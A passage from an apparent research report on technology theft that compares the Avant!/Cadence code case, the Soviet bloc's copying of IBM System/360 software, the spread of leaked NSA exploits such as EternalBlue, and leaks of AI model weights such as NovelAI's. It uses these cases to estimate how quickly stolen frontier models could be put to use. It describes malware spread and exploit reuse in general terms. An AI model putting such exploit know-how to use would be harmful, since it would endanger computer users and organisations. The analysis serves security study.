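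The second replacement was a new database called MilkyWay, which Avant! used in its next program, Apollo. Avant! said an independent expert had supervised the work with strict screening and record-keeping. Apollo replaced Aquarius in January 1998, about 25 months after the lawsuit began. Cadence never alleged that MilkyWay contained its code. Its general counsel, Smith McKeithen, conceded that Avant! had probably removed the copied lines by then, but he believed Cadence's trade secrets remained in Apollo (Goering 2001, *Cadence to seek huge damages, Apollo injunction*). No court ruled on whether Apollo contained those trade secrets.

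| Product | Replaced or withdrawn | Treatment of Cadence's code | Court order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcCell | Mid-1996 | Copied | Banned in December 1997 |
| Aquarius | January 1998, with support until February 1999 | Partly rewritten, but the court found that some remained | Banned in December 1998 |
| Apollo | Still on sale in early 2002 | Replaced by MilkyWay | None before the 2002 settlement |

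Each ban came after Avant! had moved on to the next product. Whyte had refused to ban ArcCell in March 1997, partly because a ban might have destroyed the company. The appeals court reversed him that year, reasoning that Avant! had deliberately copied the code and could not complain of the harm to its business. By the time the ban took effect, Avant! had not sold ArcCell for about 18 months.

The redesigns also suggest roughly how much time the copying saved. If Avant! had written a clean database at the start, it might have reached the market six months to two years later than it did. The delay could have been longer, because the company had many more engineers in 1996 than in 1991 and had learned from Cadence's database what a good one should do. It could also have been shorter, because some of the 25 months probably went into other parts of Apollo.

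Avant!'s redesign seems to have gone better than Hytera's. Avant!'s founders had been senior employees at Cadence, which wrote the code, so they had more of the knowledge needed for a redesign than any outsider could. They had also taken less. Hytera built its radios around Motorola's entire architecture, while Avant!, by its own account, mainly had to replace the foundation of a program it had largely written itself.

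### Did the customers stay?

Most of Avant!'s customers seem to have stayed through the changes. Aquarius still brought in a substantial part of the company's revenue in the spring of 1998, according to Tech Monitor, and some customers were still using it when the ban came in December. Tech Monitor reported that the court gave Avant! 60 days to stop supporting those customers, so they had to move to Apollo or find another supplier.

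In *Avant! Announced No Incremental Revenue Increase*, Asensio dismissed two new contracts, which Avant! valued at $57 million, as existing deals revised to move Aquarius users to Apollo before a ban. If he was right, two large customers were willing to stay with Avant! through the switch. But he also noted that Avant!'s main competitor had been winning over Avant!'s customers faster since the ban on ArcCell.

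Avant!'s revenue rose from $181 million in 1997 to $399 million in 2001, but part of the growth came from acquisitions, and the figures cover many products besides place-and-route software. Anthony put Avant!'s share of the place-and-route market at roughly half in July 2002, eleven years after the copying and four and a half years after Apollo replaced Aquarius.

By then Avant! had become a large engineering company. It spent $87 million on research and development in 2001 and had about 655 people working on it. It had also released Astro, a successor to Apollo for the next generation of chips.

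### Penalties and sale

Prosecutors first charged Avant! and several of its executives in April 1997. The company had at one time been worth more than $1 billion, but its shares fell by nearly 60 percent immediately after the arrests, according to *A Nest of Software Spies?* (Burrows, 1997). A court dismissed a later indictment in April 2000, but a grand jury issued another that August.

On 22 May 2001, shortly after the trial began, Avant!, Hsu and five others pleaded no contest, accepting conviction without admitting guilt. The charges covered trade-secret theft and violations of securities law. Four of the six people were sentenced to about one to two years in prison or jail. The Los Angeles Times' *Avant CEO Resigns After Sentencing* (2001) reported that Hsu got three years of probation and resigned as chief executive, but stayed on as chairman and took the new post of chief strategist.

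The court ordered Avant! to pay Cadence $195.4 million in restitution. Of this, $143.5 million was the estimated gross profit that Cadence lost to sales of ArcCell and Aquarius after the 1994 settlement. Cadence had claimed losses of $683.3 million. Avant! also paid $35.5 million in fines and $47.5 million to shareholders who had sued.

Cadence's civil suit continued, but the 1994 settlement limited it, because Cadence had given up its existing claims a year before its engineer found the bug. The trial court held that the settlement barred trade-secret claims over code taken before it, even if Avant! kept using the code afterwards. Cadence could still sue for copyright infringement. Cadence settled the suit in November 2002 for another $265 million.

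The payments to Cadence, the fines and the shareholder settlement add up to about $543 million, compared with Avant!'s net profits of $134 million from 1997 to 2000. The theft looks like a poor investment on these figures, but they leave out the value of the company itself. In December 2001, with the civil suit still open, Synopsys agreed to buy Avant! and pay in Synopsys shares. The financial advisers on the deal assumed that the suit might cost another $250 million to $500 million. Even so, the Avant! shares held by outside investors were worth about $718 million in March 2002.

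Synopsys completed its purchase of Avant! in June 2002. It dominated the market for tools used in the earlier, logical stage of chip design and wanted Avant!'s tools for the physical stage. Anthony worried that the combined company might make its tools work less well with competitors' tools, but the Federal Trade Commission closed its investigation for lack of concrete evidence. The settlement with Cadence that November included reciprocal licences for the disputed software, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cadence to get 265 million in settling trade secrets lawsuit*. If any of Cadence's methods were still in Apollo, Synopsys could presumably use them legally after that.

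## The Soviet bloc and IBM's System/360 software

In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its East European allies decided to build computers that could run programs written for IBM's System/360, a family of large computers that dominated the Western market. Much of the software was easy to get, but the bloc had to design and build the machines, whereas Avant!'s copied code ran on workstations that anyone could buy. Customers began receiving the bloc's machines with a usable operating system in 1973, about six years after a Soviet commission recommended the IBM design.

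The bloc called its family of computers the Unified System, or ES from the Russian initials, though Western writers often used its other name, Ryad. *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers* (Goodman and Davis, 1978) described the project as "effectively a reverse engineering" of System/360. In *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, Goodman (1979) chose a more careful phrase, "effective functional duplication", because the bloc had not made exact copies of IBM's equipment. He meant that the new machines had different parts but responded to a program in much the same way.

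### Running another company's programs

A System/360 program is a series of bit patterns. For example, the sixteen bits 0001101001000011 make the computer add the number in register 3 to the number in register 4 (registers are small stores inside the processor). Any computer that responds in the same way to every such pattern can run the program, even if its circuits are different. IBM grouped bits in eights, while the Soviet BESM-6 used groups of six and the Minsk-32 used groups of seven, so neither Soviet computer could run IBM's programs unmodified.

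The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) distinguishes three layers of software. Microprograms, the lowest layer, break each instruction into tiny steps for a particular set of circuits. The operating system manages the computer's memory, discs and printers. Applications do the user's work, such as booking airline seats. Microprograms depend most on the circuits and applications least, which largely explains which software the bloc could reuse.

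### Why the planners chose IBM

Few Soviet programs were widely used. Factories delivered computers with little software, and users wrote their own and altered the hardware, so two computers of the same model might not run the same program. In September 1969 A.A. Dorodnitsyn, a mathematician who headed the commission on the new computers, reported that Soviet software as a whole was at the level American software had reached in about 1960. According to Goodman, IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars and tens of thousands of person-years on software for System/360.

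Dorodnitsyn's commission recommended IBM's design on 27 January 1967 so that the new computers could use IBM's existing and "presumably, available" software, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*. The design's large and small models were also compatible, so a railway yard that outgrew its computer could move to a larger one without rewriting its programs. The Ural series, a Soviet attempt at a family of compatible computers, was hard to program and poorly suited to data processing.

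In August and September 1969 B.I. Rameev, who was in charge of the project's software, proposed switching from the IBM design to a related American one that ICL built in Britain and Siemens in West Germany. These companies were willing to help, and their computers were easier to obtain. His opponents replied that the project had already produced a great deal of documentation for the IBM design, and that IBM had better software, which they expected to get despite the American embargo. In December the radio industry minister and other senior officials kept the IBM design, and Rameev left. By then the choice was mainly between foreign designs, so his defeat does not show that the bloc rejected a Soviet alternative that was ready to build.

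### Open and covert sources

Much of the material was sold openly. V.K. Levin, who led the pilot project, writes in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that IBM had to supply manuals to customers all over the world, and that Soviet bookshops stocked translations of some of them. Several bloc countries also bought small and medium-sized System/360 computers legally. These came with software and the right to join SHARE, a user group whose members exchanged programs. Goodman thought that there was no effective way to keep the software from the bloc, and that a serious attempt would have hurt the United States more than the Soviet Union.

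It is harder to establish what the bloc acquired covertly. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) states that the Soviet Union secretly acquired an unknown number of System/360 computers in the mid-to-late 1960s, and that East Germany acquired a computer or major parts of one. The CIA's earlier *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) said only that such acquisitions might have helped. In *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*, Levin recalls that programmers travelled to East Germany in 1970 to use an IBM computer, and that his Moscow institute got its first IBM computer, which was second-hand and licensed, running in 1971. If the Soviet Union already had smuggled machines, the people adapting the software do not seem to have had access to them.

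Nobody has published a breakdown of which programs came through which channel. The CIA concluded in 1980 that technical information, both open and proprietary, had helped the bloc more than studying IBM's hardware had. Buyers also obtained software through dealers abroad. According to the Russian author Kuzminskiy, Soviet enterprises failed to license IBM's operating system in 1967, although Amdahl, Fujitsu and Hitachi later succeeded. Levin argues that the Unified System broke no patents because it reproduced only the outward design of IBM's computers. That may be a good defence of the machines, but it does not settle whether copying the programs was lawful.

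This makes the case a poor guide to how quickly a thief can use a well-guarded secret, but a better guide to what happens when someone has the software but no computer that can run it.

### Six years to a working system

Most of the dates below come from the museum's histories. The date for serial production comes from the CIA's 1977 report.

| Date | Event | Years since the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
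| January 1967 | Commission recommends the IBM design | 0 |
| December 1967 | Government assigns the first models to institutes | 1 |
| December 1969 | Senior officials confirm the choice | 3 |
| 1971 | The first computer, the ES-1020, passes its tests | 4 to 5 |
| Late 1972 | Serial production of two small models begins | Almost 6 |
| 1973 | Customers begin to receive the operating systems | 6 to 7 |

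The start date is open to dispute. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, wrote that a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had leaked the decision almost ten years earlier. That would put the leak in 1964, the year IBM announced System/360. But the pilot project began only in 1967, so the leak probably described an intention.

The bloc had the software, or at least a good knowledge of it, well before it had the hardware. Soviet specialists had studied System/360 software thoroughly within a year or two of its delivery to IBM's first customers. By 1968 another Soviet ministry was spending heavily on adapting the software to its own computers, which used IBM's instructions but failed because their circuits were inadequate.

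Sinovel already had turbines that matched AMSC's code, but in 1967 the Soviet Union could not yet mass-produce the integrated circuits it needed, and its magnetic discs and multilayer circuit boards were not ready either. Someone who stole a large AI model might also face a shortage of chips. Soviet planners had expected production to start in 1970, but few integrated circuits were available for the project until after 1973, and the military had first choice of the best ones. The Minsk factory had to redesign the ES-1020 within two months of the first small batch. The CIA estimated that the bloc built about 1,700 of the new computers between 1971 and 1975, while a senior Soviet planner had spoken of 12,000 to 15,000.

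IBM's software could run at once on an IBM machine, such as the one in East Germany. Running it on a computer built in the bloc took at least four years from the commission's recommendation.

### How much of IBM's code ran unchanged

The best result came from East Germany, where an ES-1040 ran applications without any problems under an unmodified copy of IBM's Disc Operating System, or DOS (unrelated to the later DOS for personal computers). But Hungarians who tried to run a System/360 program on the Soviet ES-1020 failed. The two machines belonged to the same family, so a nominally common instruction set was evidently not enough to guarantee that System/360 software would run.

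IBM's microprograms were practically useless to the bloc, because the bloc's circuits worked at different speeds from IBM's. For example, a microprogram might read the result of an addition after 200 nanoseconds, when IBM's circuit has finished. If the Soviet circuit takes 300, the microprogram reads a wrong number. The CIA saw some evidence that Soviet engineers had tried to use IBM's microprograms in the ES-1020 anyway, which may have caused its early failures. The engineers eventually had to write their own. Some early customers needed a software developer to rewrite the programs that controlled the flow of data to and from discs and printers.

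The reason for the ES-1040's success is less clear. In 1977 the CIA reported that East German engineers had taken IBM equipment apart and measured the pieces, and that the project had needed at least 7,000 person-years of scientific and engineering work to reach production prototypes. The 1980 report found that neither the ES-1040's circuit board nor its instruction logic seemed to come from any Western machine. The later finding deserves more weight because it rests partly on an examination of an actual board. Perhaps the East Germans learned in detail how the IBM machine behaved and then reproduced that behaviour with their own parts.

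Operating systems were between the two extremes. The Soviet versions, DOS ES and the more powerful OS ES, had all the main features of IBM's. Yet Western experts judged that adapting them took about as long as IBM had needed to write the originals. Programmers had to deal with many small differences between the machines. The bloc had little experience of assembling and testing large programs, and young programmers found the work tedious. The commands stayed in English, so some computer operators needed a dictionary beside them.

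Copying therefore seems to have saved little time compared with how long IBM took. It may have saved a lot compared with what the bloc could have done alone, since its programmers had never built an operating system on this scale. By the end of 1973 the versions came to more than four million instructions. Customers also got translators for widely used programming languages such as Fortran and Cobol. Soviet manufacturers had never supplied nearly as much software with a computer.

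### Few IBM applications in use

The planners had most wanted IBM's large stock of applications, but the results were disappointing. In 1977 the CIA found that most programs running on the new computers were old Minsk-32 programs that users had rewritten. Many IBM programs were written for a different kind of economy. A program that helps an American company predict which customers will buy its products is of little use to a factory when central planners choose its customers.

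Many of the machines also had too little memory. The models the CIA compared typically had about a quarter of the memory in the original design. Two years later, Goodman gave a higher estimate of not much more than half of what the planners had intended. He too listed memory among the reasons the bloc had adapted fewer applications than it might have wanted, along with a shortage of trained people. Getting the code itself was rarely the problem, because many applications were written in languages such as Fortran and Cobol and could be moved fairly easily from one computer to another.

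### Keeping up with IBM

The bloc's first models went into serial production in late 1972, after IBM had introduced System/370, the successor to System/360. The bloc followed with a second series, which had prototypes by 1976 and was just entering production in 1980.

The most important new feature was virtual memory, which lets a program use more memory than the computer has by keeping part of the data on disc and fetching it when needed. The CIA thought that Soviet or East German engineers could have added virtual memory to their earlier models in their own way, but those models could not then have run IBM's new operating system. To keep using IBM's software, the bloc had to wait and add virtual memory the way IBM had. Some second-series Soviet computers shipped in late 1979 still lacked it.

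IBM was also moving parts of its operating system into proprietary microprograms, which were harder to obtain and depended more on IBM's circuits. The bloc asked for a blanket licence for the virtual-memory software but did not get one. The CIA expected the bloc to spy more on IBM itself as a result.

The bloc could repair the operating systems and move them to new computers on its own. *Development of OS/ES System*, an East German article (Muench 1984), dates the fourth edition of OS ES to 1976 and traces the system as far as version 6.1. A team in Minsk added an emulator that let the new computers run Minsk-32 programs. But according to the CIA's 1980 report, Soviet programmers had made no significant improvements to IBM's software, and the major new features still came from IBM.

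Whether the bloc fell further behind depends on the measure. The first System/360 computers appeared in 1965, about seven years before serial production of the Soviet-bloc equivalents began. The interval for System/370 was about nine years. In 1980 the CIA forecast that the bloc's computers in the late 1980s would be comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, which implies a gap of about 15 years. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put the American lead at between three years in internal memory devices and more than ten in high-performance magnetic storage. These figures measure different things, but they give no sign that the bloc was catching up overall.

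Software may have been an exception at first. If Dorodnitsyn was right, Soviet software was about nine years behind in 1969. In 1973 customers began to receive versions of software that IBM had developed in the mid-1960s, which reduced the gap to perhaps seven or eight years.

### Was it a reasonable choice?

The bloc's dependence on IBM also affected which ideas its engineers pursued. Levin, who defends the choice, concedes that a large central computer linked to small SM-4 minicomputers worked better for remote users than the systems his old institute favoured. He writes that the institute showed no interest because the combination did not fit its habit of adapting IBM software. Systems that could serve a significant number of interactive terminals arrived only between 1985 and 1987, when personal computers were already replacing them.

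Levin's main defence is that nobody in the Soviet Union was then seriously trying to write original system software of this kind. He also points out that ICL and Siemens later fell further behind IBM, so Rameev's alternative might have aged worse. Levin had helped to lead the project, so he has a reason to defend it, but people without that interest reached similar conclusions. The CIA called the concept "sound" in 1973 and blamed the delays on poor components, outdated production methods and weak coordination.

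Goodman's comparison with other companies is more persuasive. RCA and several Japanese manufacturers also built computers around IBM's design, and he considered the Japanese the most successful. If following IBM were enough to make a computer industry fall behind, it should have held the Japanese back too. But they had much better components than the Soviet bloc and had to compete for customers.

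The bloc's departures from IBM's designs give little reason to think a more original design would have done better. The circuits of the ES-1050, one of the largest models, differed radically from those of its IBM counterpart. They ran extremely hot, and the designers mounted them on boards with twelve layers, where Americans typically used no more than four. Long after installation, some of these computers were still barely working or not working at all.

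The best argument for a Soviet design is the BESM-6, which went into production in 1965. Users liked it so much that between 1972 and 1974 Levin and his colleagues had to work out a "new philosophy" to explain why the Unified System was better. But Soviet factories built only a little over 150 BESM-6s in 12 years, and the machine had too little memory and lacked reliable discs and printers. A family based on it would have needed the same missing components as the copy of IBM's System/360, and the bloc would have had to write most of the software itself.

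## The National Security Agency's hacking tools in other hands

In April 2017 an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Four days later one of the tools was running on tens of thousands of computers around the world. The tools worked on ordinary PCs, so their new users didn't have to build machines first, as the Soviet bloc did to run IBM's software. In this section, "time to product" means the time until the tools were routinely used in attacks.

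### What the tools were

An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software, often to break into a computer. The NSA's best-known exploit, EternalBlue, used a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. The collection also included DoublePulsar, a backdoor, which is a program an intruder leaves on a computer so he can send it more instructions later. Operators launched the exploits from a control program called FuzzBunch.

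An exploit is most valuable while the flaw it uses is a zero-day, meaning the software's maker does not know about it. Once the maker fixes the flaw, the exploit fails on every computer that has the update. AMSC had no similar way to disable its stolen turbine code remotely.

### From the release to the attacks

The Shadow Brokers first appeared in August 2016, when they offered to auction the tools. On 8 January 2017 they offered files that the NSA knew to include EternalBlue, according to *In Media Res* (2018), a post on the national-security blog emptywheel. In March, Microsoft fixed the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, a month before the tools became public. The NSA may have warned Microsoft after seeing the January offer, which would explain the timing of the fix.

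CISA's *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017), a US government alert, dates the release to 14 April. The other dates follow from that:

| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases the patch for EternalBlue | 31 days before |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish the tools | 0 |
| 18 April | First internet-wide count of DoublePulsar infections | 4 |
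| 9 May | A security firm publishes source code for a re-created EternalBlue | 25 |
| 12 May | WannaCry outbreak | 28 |
| 27 June | NotPetya attack | 74 |

These intervals start with the release because the date of the theft is not publicly known, so they measure how quickly strangers could use the tools once they had them. The time to first run was at most four days and probably less than one. CyberScoop's *That was fast* reported that tutorials had been circulating on underground forums since 14 April.

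### Counting the infected computers

The security firm Below0Day scanned the internet on 18 April and found about 5.5 million computers that accepted the kind of connection EternalBlue used. It then checked them with a detection script from another firm, Countercept. Below0Day's *DoublePulsar Global Implants* (2017) reports 30,626 infected computers from that scan and 56,586 from a second scan on 21 April. Silicon UK reported that the Swiss firm Binary Edge, using the same script, counted 106,410 on 21 April and 183,107 on 24 April.

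Binary Edge's count for 21 April is nearly twice Below0Day's, so the individual figures are rough. Scans take hours and miss some computers, and restarting a computer removed DoublePulsar, which sat only in memory. But both firms found rapid growth, about 25,000 computers a day in Binary Edge's scans. That weekend the security researcher Kevin Beaumont put a vulnerable computer online as a trap, and someone infected it within 15 minutes, according to CyberScoop's *Leaked NSA tools, now infecting over 200,000 machines, will be weaponized*.

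Experts told CyberScoop that most of this was probably the work of amateurs. DoublePulsar did little harm until someone used it to install another program. Some criminals used it to install Adylkuzz, which secretly mined cryptocurrency for them on victims' computers. IBTimes UK reported that in one case they made over $22,000 before switching to a new cryptocurrency address.

### WannaCry with and without EternalBlue

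WannaCry encrypted victims' files and demanded a ransom. It allows a good comparison because the attackers had used an almost identical program before the release. Symantec, a security company, found that this earlier version hit one organisation in February 2017 and at least five more from late March. It spread with stolen passwords, so the attackers had to break into each organisation first. The 12 May version used EternalBlue to spread from computer to computer on its own, and it reached hundreds of thousands of computers in more than 150 countries.

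WannaCry would have done more damage if a researcher at the security firm Kryptos Logic had not registered a web address that the program contacted before encrypting anything. Once the address responded, the program stopped. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) reports contacts from about 727,000 internet addresses in two weeks. The number of computers may differ, since a whole office can share one address and one computer can appear under several. Kryptos Logic estimated that WannaCry had disrupted a few hundred thousand systems before its researcher registered the web address.

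The WannaCry attackers may not have worked directly from the leaked files. According to an FBI affidavit published by the Department of Justice, an analyst at the security firm RiskSense posted research on EternalBlue in April. On 9 May the firm published source code it had reverse-engineered from the exploit, so that companies could test their systems. WannaCry struck three days later. BAE Systems, which studied WannaCry, thought it probably contained some of RiskSense's code. If so, the attackers had an executable for 25 days but struck only after someone else had turned it into source code, though they may have spent those weeks on other preparations. Sinovel also had a working copy of AMSC's software before it sought the source code.

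The FBI attributes WannaCry to North Korea, partly because someone using a North Korean internet address visited the RiskSense analyst's blog on five days between 23 April and 12 May. emptywheel objects that the FBI's chronology omits the Shadow Brokers' January offer, which in its view makes other culprits more likely than the affidavit suggests. Whoever was responsible, the outbreak came 28 days after the release.

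WannaCry affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts in England's National Health Service, which had to cancel 6,912 appointments. But it earned its makers very little. By early August, about 330 victims had paid just over $140,000 in total.

### NotPetya

NotPetya, which destroyed data while posing as ransomware, struck 74 days after the Shadow Brokers released the NSA's tools, but the preparations for the attack seem to have had little to do with those tools. The US Department of Justice later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. According to the indictment, they planted the malware in updates to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program. They published their first altered update on 14 April, the day the tools were released, so they must have had access to M.E.Doc's software by then.

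Researchers at the security firm F-Secure suspected that NotPetya's developers were already working in February on the part that spread it across networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NotPetya Development May Have Started Before EternalBlue*. The developers might have obtained the exploits early, or planned to rely on stolen passwords and added the exploits after the release, but neither explanation has been proved.

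NotPetya used EternalBlue and a related exploit, EternalRomance, only as a fallback. CISA found that stolen passwords usually spread it more effectively. The attack cost FedEx about $400 million and an American drug maker more than $500 million, but much of this damage might have happened without the NSA's exploits.

Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* reports that the developers also reverse-engineered DoublePulsar and made their own version of it, probably to avoid detection. This is good evidence that they could maintain a stolen tool without the NSA's help.

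### Chinese groups with earlier copies

At least two Chinese hacking groups seem to have used NSA tools before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec's *Buckeye* (2019) reports that the Buckeye group, also known as APT3, used a variant of DoublePulsar against a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016, more than a year before the release. An hour later the group attacked an educational institution in Belgium. It installed the backdoor with its own exploit tool, which Symantec calls Bemstour. Bemstour combined a flaw that the NSA's exploits also used with a zero-day that they did not use.

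Symantec saw Buckeye using the tools but did not see how it got them. Symantec thought Buckeye might have recorded the network traffic of an NSA attack and rebuilt the tools from that. The evidence fitted this explanation better than a break-in at a poorly secured NSA server or a leak by an insider. Buckeye never used FuzzBunch, which suggests it had only a few of the tools. Researchers at Check Point, another security firm, also favoured the view that Buckeye had rebuilt the tools from captured traffic.

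Others were more cautious. CERT-EU, the EU institutions' computer emergency team, wrote only that the group "may have used" an NSA tool (*Gothic Panda possibly used DoublePulsar a year before the Shadow Brokers leak*, 2019). The security expert Bruce Schneier asked whether the Russians had stolen the tools from the Chinese or the other way round, and doubted that anyone knew (*Leaked NSA Hacking Tools*, 2019).

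Buckeye could clearly improve its exploit tool, Bemstour, which by September 2016 also worked on 64-bit versions of Windows. On those versions, it installed Buckeye's own program instead of DoublePulsar, perhaps because the group could not adapt that backdoor or preferred its own program. Someone was still developing Bemstour in March 2019, although Buckeye had apparently stopped operating in mid-2017.

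The second case concerns a group called APT31 and an exploit that Check Point named Jian, which gives an intruder who is already on a Windows computer full control of it. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021) compares it with EpMe, an NSA exploit from 2013 or earlier that was among the Shadow Brokers' files. Both programs arrange data in memory the same way and share several arbitrary constants, including a pair of Asian characters that speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean all found meaningless. Like the matching errors in Hytera's radios, these similarities are very unlikely to have arisen by chance.

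Itkin and Cohen then had to work out which group had copied the other. Jian contains special instructions for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. Those instructions make sense in EpMe, the NSA's version, because it shared that code with another exploit that worked on Windows 2000. APT31 also began renumbering the Windows service packs (large bundles of updates) but stopped partway, so zero stood for both a real version and an invalid one. A leftover debugging message refers to the flaw as an "overflow", which is a different kind of error. Itkin and Cohen concluded that APT31 had copied an exploit it only partly understood.

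Jian still worked. Its oldest timestamp is from October 2014, and Microsoft fixed the flaw it exploited only in March 2017, after Lockheed Martin's security team had caught the exploit in use. The timestamp could be faked, but the other evidence of copying does not depend on it.

Itkin and Cohen believe that APT31 had the NSA's actual files, in both 32-bit and 64-bit versions. They do not know whether the group captured them during an NSA attack on a Chinese target, found them on someone else's network or broke into the NSA's own systems. The date is also unknown, so neither Chinese case shows how much time passed between getting the tools and first running them.

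### Why it took so little time

An attacker needed only a PC and an internet connection to use the NSA's tools. Copies of Windows are much alike, so an exploit written for the NSA's targets also worked on computers in hospitals and offices. Tesla's Autopilot code, by contrast, depended on the sensors in Tesla's cars.

The tools also came ready to run. Below0Day compared FuzzBunch to Metasploit, a well-known program for running exploits, so many hackers would have found it familiar. Beaumont called the tools "reliable and easy to use". Sinovel had recruited an engineer who knew the code it wanted, whereas anyone who downloaded the NSA's tools could follow a tutorial. The tools are close to Cohen and Levinthal's extreme case of knowledge that takes no expertise to use.

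Mistakes also did the attackers little harm. An attacker whose exploit fails on one computer can try the next, whereas a turbine maker that installs faulty code may wreck a converter. Because the Shadow Brokers released the tools to everyone, the first infections show only how fast the quickest users were, and a single thief with the same files might have taken longer.

### Patches and the value of the tools

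Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) lists twelve of the leaked exploits. Microsoft had already fixed the flaws behind nine of them, in one case before it released Windows Vista in 2007. The other three did not work on any version of Windows it still supported. These exploits were therefore already useless against a fully updated computer when they leaked.

Exploits that stayed secret kept their value longer. Jian seems to have worked for more than two years, and Microsoft did not fix the zero-day in Bemstour until March 2019, almost three years after its first known use. A stolen AI model would instead lose value as newer models overtook it.

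EternalBlue remained useful because many people did not install Microsoft's patch. WannaCry struck 59 days after the patch was released. Chris Wysopal of the security firm Veracode told Fortune (2017) that the main problem was organisations that took more than eight weeks to update. Users of Windows XP and other unsupported versions had no patch to install at first.

WannaCry was still spreading long afterwards. In March 2018 the web address that disabled it received about 100 million connection attempts from 2.7 million IP addresses, according to Kryptos Logic's *Introducing Telltale and Addressing the Lingering Wannacry Threat* (2018). TechSpot's *WannaCry still lies dormant on thousands of computers* later reported more than 17 million contacts in one week, from over 630,000 addresses. The two figures cover periods of different lengths, so they do not show how fast the number of infections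 was falling.

In 2017 Beaumont expected the leaked tools to remain usable for a decade. He pointed to a Windows flaw used by Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment. The flaw became known in 2010 and was still the most exploited one in 2016. Old exploits work mainly on neglected computers. They are enough for a criminal who will take any computer he can get, but much less useful to an intelligence service that wants to enter a particular, well-maintained network.

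## AI models whose weights leaked: NovelAI, LLaMA and later cases

The closest precedents for a stolen frontier model are three AI models whose weights became public without their makers' permission: NovelAI's image generator in October 2022, Meta's language model LLaMA in March 2023, and a language model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Outsiders had each one running within about three days. As with the NSA's exploits, these times are for the quickest users only. All three models had published designs and ran on equipment that a hobbyist could buy or rent, which made them much easier to use than a closed frontier model would be.

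### NovelAI: a match in days

NovelAI began as a service that wrote stories with AI. On 3 October 2022 it added an anime-style image generator, for which users paid $10 to $25 a month. Three days later, according to *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023), hackers attacked its server and published the model and its training code. Outsiders also got some of the software behind the service. NovelAI's owner complained about copies of it in a takedown notice that the code-sharing site GitHub (2022) made public.

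NovelAI had built its model by taking Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone could download, and training it further on anime pictures. Stable Diffusion had itself reportedly leaked on the message board 4chan shortly before its planned release, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*. Hobbyists already ran Stable Diffusion at home, many of them with WebUI, a free program by a developer who goes by AUTOMATIC. They needed to change little to load NovelAI's weights into WebUI.

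The best record of the first days is a log by an anonymous hobbyist, aiamiauthor (2022), in *NovelAI Tutorial*. By 8 October, someone had compared a picture from NovelAI's own service with pictures from the leaked model, run both with and without its supporting files. This means that someone first ran the leaked model at most two days after the leak.

Getting the leaked NovelAI model to run was easier than getting it to match NovelAI's paid service. An image generator starts from random noise determined by a number called the seed. With the same seed, prompt and settings, two copies of a model should draw nearly the same picture, so volunteers could tell whether a setting was wrong by comparing their pictures with the service's. By 9 October the main model matched when it used one common method of turning noise into a picture. A second method gave different pictures until 11 October, when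 WebUI added an option to adjust the seed as NovelAI did, according to a timeline on the Chinese community site novelai.dev. A "curated" version of the model matched only in part.

NovelAI described some of its changes in a blog post after the leak. One was to take the output of the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers, from the second-to-last layer instead of the last. Volunteers were already using that setting by then.

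The leak also included hypernetworks, small add-on networks that adjust how the model responds to a prompt. WebUI could not use them at first. AUTOMATIC fixed that in *added support for hypernetworks (???)*, a change that added only 88 lines. The founder of Stability AI, which had released Stable Diffusion, reportedly accused AUTOMATIC of stealing code, which the developer denied. One function in the new file is never used and refers to settings that the rest of the change does not define. Such leftovers can be a sign of copying, as in the Chinese exploit Jian, but this one could equally come from an abandoned draft.

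### Cheap pictures in China

Ordinary people could soon use the model. By 10 October hobbyists had it running on a graphics card with 4 gigabytes of memory, according to novelai.dev. Tutorials spread quickly on Chinese social media. Until then China had no image generators of its own, and language, payment and policy barriers had kept most people there from using foreign ones.

Zhang and colleagues used the leak as a natural experiment. Using 197,068 records from a large Chinese platform where customers hire artists, they compared paintings of anime characters with wallpaper designs, which the leaked model could not produce. If prices for the two would otherwise have moved together, the leak should explain any gap that opened in October 2022. They report that the average price of character paintings fell by 64 percent, orders rose by 121 percent and revenue rose by 56 percent.

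These figures fit together if they are changes in logarithms, which add instead of multiplying (−64 plus 121 is 57). In that case the price fell by about 47 percent, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 75 percent. The figures cannot all be ordinary percentages, because a 64 percent fall in price and a 121 percent rise in orders would reduce revenue by about a fifth. Either way the effect was large, and it appeared in data that ended in February 2023, so the time to product was at most a few months. Artists who had joined the platform before the leak still won 97 percent of the orders.

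The estimate of the leak's effect also includes the effect of anything else that influenced anime art but not wallpaper in those months, such as a competing generator. Still, the leak is a good explanation for a sudden change in a market that had been stable until then.

### What outsiders built on it

Outsiders could build on NovelAI's model as well as run it. By 11 October WebUI users could train their own hypernetworks. Many of the anime models that hobbyists later published were merges that included the leaked weights. To merge two models, a hobbyist averages their corresponding weights, so 0.4 and 0.8 become 0.6. This works only if the models have the same structure, and usually only if they also derive from the same earlier model, as those built on Stable Diffusion do. Nobody seems to have counted these merges, and their creators had a legal reason not to advertise what was in them.

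NovelAI could not get the files back. Links to the model were going dead by 19 October, but the company wrote in its takedown notice that it had caught the same user distributing its model and code for the second time. The notice, which GitHub filed under 30 November, also listed 23 further copies of that user's repository.

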